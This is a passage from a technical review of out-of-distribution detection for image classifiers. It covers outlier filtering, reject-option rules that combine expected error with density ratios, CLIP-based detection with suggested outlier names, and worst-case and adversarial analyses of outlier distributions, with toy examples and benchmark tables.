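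Theorem 3 bounds how these errors affect the final detector. One term in the bound is R* multiplied by the ratio of in-distribution images to outliers in the mixture, which is 9 with 10% outliers and 19 with 5%. More data does not remove this term. If many in-distribution images are ambiguous, R* is large and the guarantee is weak. SAL therefore depends on class labels even though its target is a binary discriminator.

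The measured errors support this. When the outliers were texture images, the filter missed 17% of them for CIFAR-10 and 30% for CIFAR-100, which is harder to classify. It also wrongly kept 1.8% of the CIFAR-10 images and 3.7% of the CIFAR-100 images. If outliers made up a tenth of the mixture, as in the main experiments, about a third of the images the filter kept for CIFAR-100 were in-distribution.

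Filtering still strengthens the signal considerably, raising the share of outliers from 10% in the mixture to about 68% among the candidates. If the wrongly kept images were a random sample of in-distribution images, the formula for mixtures would turn ratios of 0.2 and 5 into 0.46 and 3.7, compared with 0.92 and 1.4 before filtering. But the filter selects images with unusual gradients, so the final detector learns to score in-distribution images of that kind as more likely to be outliers.

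Filtering also changes the outlier model. An outlier that the filter misses never appears among the candidates, so an unconstrained model that solved the training problem exactly would assign such inputs probability 1 of being in-distribution. For CIFAR-100 and textures, its FPR would be about 30%. SAL's finite network had an FPR of 5.7%, so it must have generalized from the textures among the candidates to those the filter missed.

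Performance depends heavily on the choice of filter. When Du and colleagues replaced theirs with another gradient-based score, the average FPR rose from 1.9% to 23.8%, which is worse than outlier exposure without any filter.

Peng and colleagues filter the mixture by energy. They first train on labelled data alone and record the distribution of energy scores. For CIFAR-10, they add unlabelled images that score above the 90th percentile to the training set, labelled with their predicted class. They use those below the 30th percentile as outliers and discard the rest. They repeat the selection in every later pass through the data, then use the final selection in a second round of training.

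On their benchmarks, where the unlabelled images come from a different dataset, this gave an average FPR of 13.1% for CIFAR-10 and 60.4% for CIFAR-100, compared with 22.8% and 76.9% for an earlier method based on clustering. Discarding uncertain images accounts for much of the benefit, since the CIFAR-10 rate was 20.5% without that step. The method has no guarantee like SAL's, and an outlier with a high enough energy score can enter training as a member of a known class.

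*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* applies WOODS to photographs of plant diseases, with a mixture of held-out plant images and unrelated photographs. It describes using unlabelled data as the most realistic assumption among the methods it compares. Labelled and unlabelled outliers lead to the same ideal ranking, so any gap between WOODS and the six-output model from the previous section must come from estimation or differences in how they score inputs.

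### Outliers with class labels of their own

Some collections of outliers are themselves sorted into classes. A hospital may have a few images of each of many rare diseases, for instance, too few to diagnose any of them reliably. Instead of a single background class, a network can then have one output for each outlier class. If outlier class j makes up a share p(j|o) of the outliers,

p(x|o) = Σ_j p(j|o) p(x|j,o)

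An ideal classifier's outputs for the outlier classes add up to 1 − p(i|x). Subtracting their sum from one gives s₁ again, so the extra labels don't change the ideal score.

Class labels on the outliers let us change the outlier model. Suppose that one class of outliers occurs only at c and another only at d, and that 90% of the proxies belong to the first class. The density ratios at c and d are 0.28 and 0.5, so the detector flags c first. If both classes will be equally common in deployment, we can give them equal weight in training, which requires the labels. The ratios become 0.5 and 0.1, and the detector flags d first.

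Separate outlier classes can also help a network with limited capacity. Suppose a single feature z feeds a linear last layer, with in-distribution inputs near z = 0 and outliers near −2 and 2. If the in-distribution logit is zero everywhere, a single background logit wz + b cannot be positive at both −2 and 2 and negative at 0. Two outlier classes with logits z − 1 and −z − 1 can separate the outliers from the in-distribution inputs. A network with a single background class would first have to learn features that bring the two groups of outliers together. Peng and colleagues train the network to learn such features by treating all selected outliers as one concept in a contrastive loss. In their final round of training, this lowered the CIFAR-10 rate from 14.7% to 13.1%.

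Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use only the names of outlier classes, without any outlier images. Their method, EOE, relies on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to measure how well an image matches a text. A language model receives the names of the known classes and suggests other things that look similar. For a horse, it might suggest a zebra. CLIP then compares each image with all the names, and a softmax turns the similarities into numbers q(k|x) that add up to one. The score is

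max over known names of q(k|x) − 0.25 · max over outlier names of q(k|x)

Even if q were the exact class posterior, the EOE score would differ from s₁, which adds up the probabilities of all the known classes. Suppose one image has probability 0.45 for each of two known names and 0.10 for an outlier name, while another has 0.60 for a known name and 0.40 for an outlier name. Their s₁ values are 0.90 and 0.60, but their EOE scores are 0.425 and 0.50, which reverses their order. Like s₂, EOE penalizes images that could belong to several known classes.

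In practice, q is far from a class posterior. The similarities lie between −1 and 1 and enter the softmax without rescaling, so no name can receive more than about 7.4 times the value of another. With 200 known bird species, even a perfect match would receive less than 4%. These values can still rank images well.

Cao and colleagues tested EOE on birds, cars, food and pets, with unrelated photographs as outliers. The average FPR at 95% TPR was 0.21% for EOE, 0.69% for the maximum logit and 2.68% for a confidence score. The last two scores use only the known names, so comparing EOE with the confidence score alone overstates the value of the outlier names. When the outliers were textures, the rate was 2.15% for the maximum logit, 0.64% for EOE, and 0.17% when CLIP received the names of the actual outlier classes. When the outliers were photographs of places, the rates were 0.33%, 0.17% and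 0.12%, in the same order.

Names can therefore replace outlier images when a model can already match names to images. The list of names then acts as the outlier model, so mistakes in it directly affect the detector. Cao and colleagues remove suggested names that exactly match a known class, but a synonym such as "automobile" for "car" would pass this check and lower the scores of ordinary car images.

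## Whether the goal is to find outliers or to avoid errors

People often install an outlier detector to stop a classifier from giving wrong answers, but classifiers also make errors on ambiguous inputs from the training distribution. A score that is excellent at finding outliers can be poor at avoiding errors, so two people may prefer different scores because they have different tasks.

### Chow's rule

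Suppose first that there are no outliers and that the model may decline to answer at a cost ε. Let ℓ(y, y′) be the loss from answering y′ when the true class is y. The expected loss of the best answer to x is

r(x) = min over y′ of Σ_y p(y|x,i) ℓ(y, y′)

Answering has expected loss r(x) and declining has loss ε, so declining is better when r(x) > ε. Chow published this rule in 1970. Under zero-one loss, where a wrong answer has loss 1 and a right answer has loss 0, r(x) is 1 − m(x), where m(x) is the highest class posterior. The rule then declines when the confidence m(x) is below 1 − ε.

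In the toy world, a classifier that answers every input is wrong 17.6% of the time. If it may decline a quarter of its inputs and declines those with the lowest confidence, it declines every c, and the error rate on the rest falls to 6.7%. If it instead declines those with the lowest density, it declines every d and four fifths of the c inputs, and the error rate on the rest is 10%.

Confidence is no longer the right score when some errors are worse than others. Suppose missing a disease carries a loss of 10 and a false diagnosis a loss of 1. For a patient who is ill with probability 0.1, the best answer is "ill", with an expected loss of 0.9. For a patient who is ill with probability 0.5, the best answer is also "ill", but the expected loss is 0.5. Chow's rule therefore declines to classify the first patient sooner, although the classifier's confidence is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the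 second.

It can be hard to assign a loss to declining an input. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, study two goals that don't require one. The first is to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping the average loss on answered inputs below a target. The second is to minimize that average loss while answering at least a given share of inputs. They prove that a threshold on r(x) is optimal for both, with a random choice for inputs exactly at the threshold. With a target error rate of 10% in the toy world, the best policy answers every a, b and d input and about a quarter of the c inputs. It gets half of those c inputs wrong, which is allowed because the target applies only to the average over all answered inputs.

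### When errors and outliers both cost something

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, add outliers to this problem. Let declining an in-distribution input cost c₁, answering an outlier cost c₂, and declining an outlier cost nothing. At a particular x, the two actions contribute these amounts to the expected loss:

answer: p(x|i) p(i) r(x) + p(x|o) p(o) c₂
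decline: p(x|i) p(i) c₁

Dividing both by p(x|i) p(i) shows that the model should decline when

r(x) + μ · p(x|o)/p(x|i) > c₁, with μ = c₂ p(o)/p(i)

This is their Theorem 1. (If declining an outlier also carries a penalty, it is subtracted from c₂.) The left side is a rejection score, so higher values favor declining. It adds the expected error to the inverse density ratio, weighted by μ.

Lemma 3.1 of Narasimhan and colleagues gives the same rule for zero-one loss with different constants. They put a weight c_in on declined in-distribution inputs, c_out on answered outliers, and the remaining 1 − c_in − c_out on errors. The model should then decline when

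(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − m(x)) + c_out · p(x|o)/p(x|i) > c_in

If c_out is zero, the optimal rule is Chow's rule, which is a threshold on confidence. If c_in and c_out add up to one, classification errors have no weight, and the optimal rule is a threshold on the density ratio. Confidence and the density ratio are therefore optimal at opposite ends of one family of tasks.

With uniform outliers, the toy world gives these rejection scores:

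| Input | Expected error | p(x\|o)/p(x\|i) | Score, μ = 0.05 | Score, μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| b | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| c | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| d | 0.01 | 5.00 | 0.26 | 1.01 |

The model should decline c first when μ is 0.05 and d first when μ is 0.2. The order switches at μ = 0.1225, where 0.50 + μ equals 0.01 + 5μ.

If answering an outlier is as bad as making an error, μ is the odds of meeting an outlier, and the switch comes when outliers make up 10.9% of inputs. If answering an outlier is ten times as bad, the switch comes at 1.2%. The share of outliers affects the ranking here, unlike in pure outlier detection, so two teams with the same classifier and the same kind of outliers may need different scores.

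### Constraints instead of costs

Costs are often hard to compare, so Franc and colleagues also define two constrained versions of the task. Both minimize the average loss on the in-distribution inputs that the model answers, and both require a minimum TPR. One also sets a maximum FPR, while the other sets a minimum precision, which is the share of answered inputs that are in-distribution. Only the precision version depends on how common outliers are.

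The optimal rejection score is again r(x) + μ p(x|o)/p(x|i) in both versions, but the constraints now determine μ. Each constraint enters the problem with a multiplier, and every quantity is a sum over answered inputs of p(x|i) r(x), p(x|i) or p(x|o). Dividing each input's contribution by p(x|i) gives the additive form.

In the toy world, suppose the FPR must be at most 75%. If the TPR must be at least 75%, declining c gives the lowest error rate. If the TPR must be at least 95%, declining c rejects too many in-distribution inputs, and the model can meet both constraints only by declining d.

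Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive an explicit weight for a closely related task. They minimize (1 − α) times the average loss on answered in-distribution inputs plus α times the FPR, with a TPR of at least t. The weight is then

μ = α t / (1 − α)

When t = 0.9 in the toy world, setting α = 0.1 gives μ = 0.1, so c goes first. Raising α to 0.2 gives μ = 0.225, so d goes first instead.

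*SCOD* also extends the known impossibility result for outlier detection to this task. No algorithm trained only on in-distribution data can learn a near-optimal rule for every possible outlier distribution, unless all the candidate rules decline the same inputs.

### Why a product is not optimal in general

The score s₂, which multiplies p(i|x) by m(x), is optimal if an error and an answered outlier both cost 1 and declining costs ε for every input, outliers included. The model should then decline when s₂(x) < 1 − ε. With λ = p(o)/p(i) as before, this condition rearranges to

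r(x) + (1 − ε) λ · p(x|o)/p(x|i) > ε

At any single threshold, s₂ therefore gives an additive rule, but the rule's weight changes with the threshold. A score with a fixed μ can rank the inputs differently than s₂ does.

If one toy input in six is an outlier, λ is 0.2, and s₂ is 0.42 for c and 0.50 for d. A detector that uses s₂ therefore declines c first, while one that uses the additive score with μ = 0.2 declines d first. Declining a hundred inputs at d, half of which are outliers, avoids about 50 bad answers and turns away 50 in-distribution inputs. Declining a hundred at c avoids about 58 bad answers but turns away 83 in-distribution inputs. If a doctor has to review every declined case, s₂ makes better use of the doctor's time. The additive score with fixed μ is better if the only harm in declining is to in-distribution users who get no answer.

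Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, propose a different product, called SIRC. As a rejection score based on confidence, it is

(1 − m(x)) · (1 + exp(−b(v(x) − a)))

Here v(x) is a second score that tends to be lower for outliers, such as the sum of the absolute values of the network's features. The constant a is set to three standard deviations below the average of v on in-distribution data, and b to one over that standard deviation. The second factor is then about 1.05 for an average input, 2 for an input three standard deviations below average, and 21 for an input six below. Confidence alone ranks ordinary inputs, and v matters only when it is unusually low.

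The product fails for outliers that the classifier labels with certainty, because the score is zero whenever 1 − m(x) is zero, however clearly v(x) marks the input as an outlier. If v is the log of the density ratio and b is 1, the toy scores are 0.5(1 + κ) for c and 0.01(1 + 5κ) for d, where κ is a positive number set by a. SIRC therefore declines c first for every κ, even when the penalty for answering outliers is so high that d should be declined first. Narasimhan and colleagues and *SCOD* both point out that the optimal rule does not have SIRC's form.

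Xia and Bouganis rejected adding a multiple of v to confidence because it improved outlier detection only by making error detection much worse. This does not contradict the additive rule, which adds a density ratio rather than an arbitrary outlier score. If v is the log density ratio, the optimal score is 1 − m(x) + μ exp(−v(x)). The second term becomes negligible when v is high, which is how SIRC was designed to behave.

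### Better at finding outliers, worse at avoiding errors

Xia and Bouganis mainly object to how researchers evaluate detectors. An outlier benchmark penalizes a score for confusing outliers with in-distribution inputs that the classifier gets wrong, although a user would want to reject both. It also rewards a score for giving those misclassified inputs values closer to those of correctly classified ones.

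They trained classifiers on 200 ImageNet classes and measured two rates at the threshold that accepts 95% of correctly classified images. These are the results for a ResNet-50, with the outlier rate averaged over nine sets:

| Score | Errors accepted | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 52% | 43% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% |
| ViM | 78% | 38% |
| SIRC (confidence and residual) | 52% | 35% |

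The residual measures how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features, and ViM adds it to the energy score. Compared with confidence, energy and ViM accept fewer outliers but many more errors, while SIRC accepts fewer outliers and no more errors.

The classifier was wrong on 19% of in-distribution images. If accepting an outlier is as bad as accepting a misclassified image, the rates in the table imply that outliers would have to make up about 30% of all inputs before energy made fewer of these mistakes in total than confidence did. On iNaturalist's plant and animal photographs, energy did better than confidence in an ordinary outlier test because it ranked misclassified images higher. The two scores separated outliers from correctly classified images about equally well.

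### Do additive scores work in practice?

Franc and colleagues illustrate their theory with a one-dimensional problem in which they know every distribution. Three classes are centred at −1, 1 and 3, and the outliers form a narrow cluster at 3, where the classifier is confident. They require a TPR of at least 70% and an FPR of at most 20%, and measure the error rate on the in-distribution inputs that the classifier answers:

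| Score | AUC for outliers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 0.88 | 15.7% |
| Expected error plus 0.2 × ratio | 0.86 | 14.3% |
| Expected error only | 0.76 | cannot meet the constraints |
| Sum with the weight chosen to fit | 0.88 | 13.3% |

Of the scores that can meet the constraints, the best pure outlier detector has the highest error rate.

Their tests on images are less informative. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, they combined confidence with a score based on distances to nearby training examples. At a TPR of 80%, the error rate was 0.676% for confidence, 0.665% for distance and 0.652% for the sum. The gain over confidence is about two images in 8,000. They set the limit on the FPR at the highest rate among the methods compared, so every method could meet it. The error rate for confidence was identical on all three sets of outliers. The sum also has a built-in advantage,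 because they chose its weight on the evaluation data and could recover either single score by changing the weight.

Narasimhan and colleagues ran a harder test with CIFAR-100. Half of the test inputs were outliers, and answering an outlier was penalized three times as heavily as an error. They varied the share of declined inputs and averaged the loss on the rest. Two of their methods use the additive rule. One treats an existing outlier score, the total size of the features, as a density ratio. The other learns the ratio from a wild mixture, after correcting for the in-distribution inputs in it.

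In two experiments the outliers in the mixture came from a different source than the test outliers (either random internet photographs or OpenImages), and in a third they came from the same source. Averaged over five sets of test outliers, the losses were:

| Method | Uses the mixture | Random photographs | OpenImages | Same source as test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | No | 0.344 | 0.314 | 0.325 |
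| SIRC with feature size | No | 0.327 | 0.288 | 0.291 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.268 | 0.256 | 0.250 |
| Additive with feature size | No | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.235 |
| Additive with learned ratio | Yes | 0.255 | 0.248 | 0.212 |

Learning the ratio worked best when the training outliers matched the test outliers, even though outliers made up only 10% of the mixture in that experiment, compared with 90% in the other two. On house numbers, for example, the learned ratio had a loss of 0.221 after training on house numbers and 0.289 after training on random photographs. With mismatched outliers, the additive score did as well or better without outlier data.

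Small differences between the columns mean little. The confidence score does not use the mixture, yet its loss on one set of scenes was 0.392 in the first experiment and 0.291 in the second, so something besides the training outliers must have changed.

SIRC and the additive score with feature size combine the same two quantities, and the additive score was clearly better on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it did worse than both SIRC and confidence alone on all eight sets of outliers. With the residual in place of feature size, the additive score was the best method on five of the eight sets but did worse than confidence alone on the other three.

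Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the loss from plugging in estimates is bounded by the errors in the estimated class probabilities and density ratio. Neither feature size nor the residual is an estimate of a density ratio, so the guarantee is of little use for these versions of the method. When the outlier score is poor, SIRC falls back on confidence, while in a sum the bad score can outweigh confidence. The additive form is optimal with the true ratio, but SIRC can be the safer choice when a crude substitute replaces that ratio.

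### Correct answers against wrong answers

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) compares the density of inputs that the classifier gets right, p_c(x), with the density of those it gets wrong, p_w(x), without separating outliers from in-distribution inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x) is the optimal score for deciding when to answer.

If every answer to an outlier counts as wrong, right answers at x are proportional to p(i|x) m(x) and wrong ones to 1 − p(i|x) m(x). The ratio of right to wrong answers is therefore proportional to s₂(x)/(1 − s₂(x)) and ranks inputs exactly as s₂ does. Confidence is optimal if it equals the probability of a correct answer (Heng and Soh, Theorem 1). With outliers present, the network's confidence must equal s₂ to meet this condition, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect that it will.

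Researchers who want to avoid errors are mostly interested in shifts that keep the labels, such as from photographs of cats to paintings of cats. A classifier's correct answer on a painting is useful, so a detector that flags every painting would be good at finding outliers but bad at telling errors from correct answers.

To estimate the ratio, they modified two outlier scores. Their version of the Mahalanobis detector fits separate Gaussians to the training inputs that the classifier gets right and to those it gets wrong, and compares the two distances. They changed a nearest-neighbour score in the same way. For a CLIP model tested on ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, the following averages run from 0 for a perfect ranking to 1 for a random one:

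| Score | Average |
|---|---|
| Energy | 1.15 |
| SIRC | 0.82 |
| Mahalanobis, usual version | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours, usual version | 0.47 |
| Confidence | 0.39 |
| Mahalanobis, right against wrong | 0.28 |
| Nearest neighbours, right against wrong | 0.23 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.20 |
| Logit gap plus nearest neighbours, right against wrong | 0.16 |

Changing the target from closeness to the training data to closeness to the correct answers halved the figure for both distance scores. On product reviews, the best combination barely improved on confidence (0.387 compared with 0.401 under a shift), so the gain depends on the model and the data.

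The best score in the table, from Heng and Soh, is also a sum, but unlike the additive rule it adds approximate log ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. They claim in Lemma 2 that such a sum is optimal if the true densities have a matching product form. They state the lemma for any increasing functions of the two ratios, but it holds only for logarithms. For example, the ratios 4 and ¼ have the same product as 1 and 1 but a different sum.

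### Regret and active learning

Researchers also use outlier detection to test estimates of epistemic uncertainty (the part due to limited data). Paplhám and colleagues compare it with three other tests and find that each has a different optimal score:

- Outlier detection calls for the density ratio, which does not depend on the classifier or its loss.
- Selective prediction calls for the expected loss of the current model, as in Chow's rule.
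- The regret task calls for the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor.
- Active learning, where the model requests new labels, calls for the expected improvement from retraining with one more label.

If a model correctly gives an ambiguous photograph a 50% chance each of being a cat or a dog, its expected error is high, but its regret is zero because no model could do better. A detector built for selective prediction declines the photograph, while one built for the regret task accepts it. For tasks that limit both loss and regret, Paplhám and colleagues prove that the optimal score is a weighted sum of the unavoidable loss and the regret.

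They demonstrate the differences with a one-dimensional regression problem in which every optimal score has an exact formula. One region has a rapidly changing target and little noise, another has very few training points, and a third is very noisy. Each score selects 20% of the inputs. Selective prediction selects the noisy region, the regret task selects places where the fitted curve is wrong, and outlier detection selects the region with few training points. The overlap between two selections, measured as the number of inputs in both divided by the number in either, was 0.26 for selective prediction and regret, and at most 0.01 for selective prediction and any other task. The scores contain no estimation error, so a better method could not make these selections agree.

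They then tested 14 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10H, which provides about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image and so allows an estimate of regret. They ranked the methods separately on each task. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tasks rank the methods identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated:

| Pair of tasks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Regret and outlier detection, CIFAR-100 as outliers | 0.18 |
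| Regret and outlier detection, less similar images | 0.04 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 |
| Active learning and outlier detection | 0.34 to 0.35 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 |

The low correlations are imprecise because they come from only 14 methods, but random variation in training does not explain them. Repeating the regret test with a different random seed gave results that correlated at 0.93 with the originals. The correlation between regret and outlier detection also depends on the loss. The table uses log loss, and two other losses gave correlations from 0.22 to 0.53. On photographs of faces labelled with apparent age, the correlation was 0.64 for outliers that resembled faces and 0.47 for unrelated photographs.

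The close agreement between regret and selective prediction depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10H, the networks' expected loss and regret ranked the images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. On one set of tree photographs, Paplhám and colleagues trained the networks on the full distribution of human labels, so most of the remaining loss was unavoidable. The correlation between the rankings of methods by regret and by selective prediction then fell to 0.25.

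## What happens when the outliers are not the ones assumed

Even when the only goal is to detect outliers, the optimal score p(x|i)/p(x|o) requires an outlier model, and nobody knows p(x|o) before any outliers have been observed. A designer can average over several plausible outlier models, design for the worst one, or train on a broad set of proxy outliers and hope that the detector also works on others.

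### Averaging over outlier models

Take a fixed score s and suppose that every outlier is the same input z. The AUC is then

A_s(z) = P( s(X) > s(z) ) + ½ P( s(X) = s(z) )

where X is a random in-distribution input. For any other outlier model, the AUC is the average of this quantity over the outliers:

AUC = Σ_z p(z|o) A_s(z)

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous inputs. The toy world has these values:

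| All outliers at | Density | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| c | 0.825 | 0.875 |
| d | 0.975 | 0.025 |

For example, if 70% of the outliers are at d and 10% are at each of the other inputs, the density column gives 0.1 × (0.20 + 0.55 + 0.825) + 0.7 × 0.975 = 0.84, as in the first section.

The AUC of a fixed score is therefore linear in p(x|o). Suppose the candidate outlier models are p₁, …, p_J, with probabilities w₁, …, w_J. The expected AUC is

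Σ_j w_j Σ_z p_j(z) A_s(z) = Σ_z p̄(z) A_s(z), where p̄(z) = Σ_j w_j p_j(z)

The right side is the ordinary AUC against outliers with density p̄. The density ratio p(x|i)/p̄(x) therefore gives the best expected AUC, and the single outlier model p̄ is enough to account for uncertainty about the outliers. The same score minimizes the expected FPR at 95% TPR, because in-distribution data alone set the threshold for any given score, and the fraction of outliers accepted is again linear in p(x|o).

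Of the first section's two outlier models, density is optimal for "mostly d" and confidence for "mostly c". If "mostly d" has probability w, density has the best expected AUC whenever w is above about 13%, and confidence only when w is below 0.7%. Between those values, d moves down the best ranking in steps as w falls. Density is best over a much wider range because, as the table shows, switching from density to confidence gains 0.05 on outliers at a, b or c but loses 0.95 on outliers at d.

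Confirmed outliers update these probabilities. Starting from even odds, a single outlier at d raises the probability of "mostly d" to 97%. Confidence becomes the best score only after three outliers at c, with none elsewhere.

Expected cost requires a different average. If the share of outliers is ten times as large under one candidate model as under another, the first model should get ten times the weight, because every missed outlier adds to the cost.

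The score with the best average AUC can still do worse than guessing on some outliers. When one unknown toy input received 70% of the outliers, density had the best average AUC, 0.64. Its AUC is 0.84 if that input is d but 0.375 if it is a. A constant score, which is no better than guessing, always has an AUC of 0.5.

### Outliers where the score is highest

Any score fails if all the outliers are at the input it ranks highest. The AUC is then half the probability that an in-distribution input ties with them. In the toy world, this AUC is 0.20 for density and 0.025 for confidence. A detector that accepts inputs above a threshold accepts all of these outliers. The worst-case AUC can't exceed 0.5, and only a score that is constant on in-distribution inputs reaches it.

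For every score, A_s(z) averages ½ over random in-distribution inputs z, because two independent draws from the same distribution are equally likely to rank either way. So if one score does better than another on outliers in one part of the in-distribution region, it must do worse in another part, and the gains and losses cancel exactly when weighted by probability. For example, A_s(z) is 0.95 higher for density than for confidence at d, which has probability 0.05, and 0.05 lower at the other three inputs, which have total probability 0.95.

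Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, for almost any score, there is an outlier distribution that differs from the in-distribution but makes the detector no better than guessing at every threshold. They construct it by moving probability between inputs with equal scores, which leaves the distribution of scores unchanged.

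In their example, in-distribution inputs follow a standard normal distribution in the plane. To create an outlier, they draw a point from the same distribution and, if its coordinates have opposite signs, flip the sign of the second. Flipping a sign doesn't change the point's distance from the centre, so its density stays the same and the density score has an AUC of 0.5. The typicality score also fails, because it depends only on the density. But the density ratio has an AUC of 0.75, because the outliers occupy only two of the four quadrants.

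Their second example moves every point onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. Density again has an AUC of 0.5. The density ratio separates outliers from in-distribution inputs perfectly, because an in-distribution input has zero probability of falling exactly on that line.

This construction requires different inputs with the same score. It is impossible for density in the toy world because all four density scores differ, but placing the outliers at the highest-scoring input still works.

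Zhang and colleagues also show that a poor density model can detect outliers better than a perfect one. They treated a published Glow model of CIFAR-10 as the true in-distribution, so that they knew its density exactly, and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. With photographs of faces as the outliers, the true density had an AUC of 0.96 and the smaller model had 0.98. The true density is optimal only for certain outliers, and the smaller model's errors happened to lower the density of faces more than that of in-distribution images.

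### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The trade-off applies only where in-distribution inputs occur. If outliers never occur there, the true density is a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume no overlap for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, though they acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption.

Even under this assumption, a small error in the estimated density can break the guarantee. Suppose there are a million equally likely in-distribution images and 10,000 possible outliers. If a model moves 1% of the probability to the outliers, spread evenly, each in-distribution image has a probability of 0.99 in a million and each outlier has 1 in a million. The model's average log probability on in-distribution images falls by only 0.01, and 99% of the images it generates are still in-distribution. But every outlier now scores above every in-distribution image,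 so the AUC falls from 1 to 0. With only 100 possible outliers, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same effect on the AUC.

This error is easy to correct when the outliers are known. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of clothing images and lower that of handwritten digits. The AUC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The network can therefore represent a suitable density, but it was trained on the same kind of outlier that was used in the test.

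Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study whether a detector can learn its task without such help. Their paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, uses the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, comes close to the best achievable loss with high probability. They derive a necessary condition for learnability. In-distribution data alone do not make outlier detection learnable for every outlier distribution.

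In the toy world, a learner that sees only in-distribution samples gets the same data whether the outliers are mostly at d or mostly at c, so it produces the same detector in both cases. But the best detector ranks c above d in the first case and d above c in the second, and more in-distribution data cannot show which case holds. The learner needs the possible outlier models to be restricted to a set for which one detector is nearly optimal in every case. Such a detector exists when the in-distribution and outlier distributions do not overlap, although the learner must still find the boundary between them.

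### An adversary who chooses the outliers

An intruder who has watched a legitimate user can copy the user's most common actions, and perhaps perform them more consistently than the user does. A density score would then score the intruder's actions higher than the user's. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) extends a 2006 conference paper that treats this problem as a game.

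In the game, the designer knows p(x|i) exactly and chooses a probability r(x) of flagging each input, keeping the false-alarm rate at or below δ. The adversary sees this rule and chooses the outlier distribution. If every distribution is allowed, the adversary puts all the outliers on the input with the lowest r(x). A deterministic rule must leave at least one input unflagged, so it catches no outliers. The best randomized rule flags every input with probability δ and catches a fraction δ of the outliers, no better than guessing.

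Most methods in this field flag the least probable inputs until they use up the false-alarm budget. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that this has the best worst case among deterministic rules if the adversary's options meet two conditions:

- If an allowed distribution puts more outliers on the more common of two inputs, another allowed distribution favors the rarer one by at least as much and is the same everywhere else.
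- If two inputs are equally common, the adversary may swap their outlier probabilities.

A score that is optimal in this sense may still be useless. For example, the set of all distributions meets both conditions, but for that set, flagging the least probable inputs catches no outliers.

When the first condition fails, a density rule may not be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, three inputs have in-distribution probabilities of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85 and outlier probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97. The designer may flag up to 10% of in-distribution inputs. Flagging only the rarest input catches 1% of the outliers, and flagging only the second catches 2%. Nearly all the outliers are at the most common input, so a randomized rule does better by using the full 10% there. It flags that input 11.8% of the time and catches 11.4% of the outliers.

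To give the designer a chance, El-Yaniv and Nisenson require the outliers to differ from the in-distribution by a minimum amount. One measure they use is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ_x p(x|o) log₂ [ p(x|o) / p(x|i) ]

A large divergence forces the adversary to use inputs that are rare in the in-distribution. Requiring a large divergence in the opposite direction would not do this, because the adversary could make it arbitrarily large by almost never using one particular input.

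Suppose D must be at least 3 bits in the toy world. Putting 80% of the outliers at d and 20% at a gives exactly 3 bits, since 0.8 × log₂ 16 + 0.2 × log₂ ½ = 3.2 − 0.2. The adversary can do slightly better by putting 77% at d and the rest at c. A detector that flags every d therefore catches at least 77% of the outliers, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the minimum is 1.3 bits, the adversary can put every outlier at a, which gives 1.32 bits, and the same detector catches nothing.

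El-Yaniv and Nisenson also show that when the divergence requirement is strict enough to prevent the simple attack on the least-flagged input, the adversary's best distribution uses at most two inputs. The designer can then find the best randomized rule with a linear program. In simulations with 50 inputs and a 5% false-alarm rate, deterministic and randomized rules both did poorly when the required divergence was small. Randomized rules missed clearly fewer outliers than deterministic ones until the required divergence became large.

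### How well broad proxies transfer

A discriminator trained on a pool of several kinds of proxy outliers uses their average density as its outlier model, weighted by each kind's share of the pool. The hope is that real outliers will resemble this average, but no calculation can show whether they will, so the approach depends on experiments.

Bitterwolf and colleagues designed their 2022 benchmark to separate the effect of the score from other differences between methods. The in-distribution was CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and OpenImages supplied the proxies. The methods in the table below used the same network architecture, image augmentation and training schedule. No method saw the test outliers during training or tuning. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, the FPRs at 95% TPR were:

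| Outliers | Ordinary confidence | Outlier exposure (s₃) | Background class, s₁ | Background class, s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages, held out | 63.71% | 3.46% | 0.05% | 1.65% |
| House numbers | 47.87% | 9.58% | 2.36% | 7.51% |
| Classrooms | 50.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Uniform noise | 17.51% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.05% |
| Smoothed noise | 65.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.43% | 54.05% | 72.00% | 55.16% |
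| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.44% | 42.33% | 56.41% | 44.57% |
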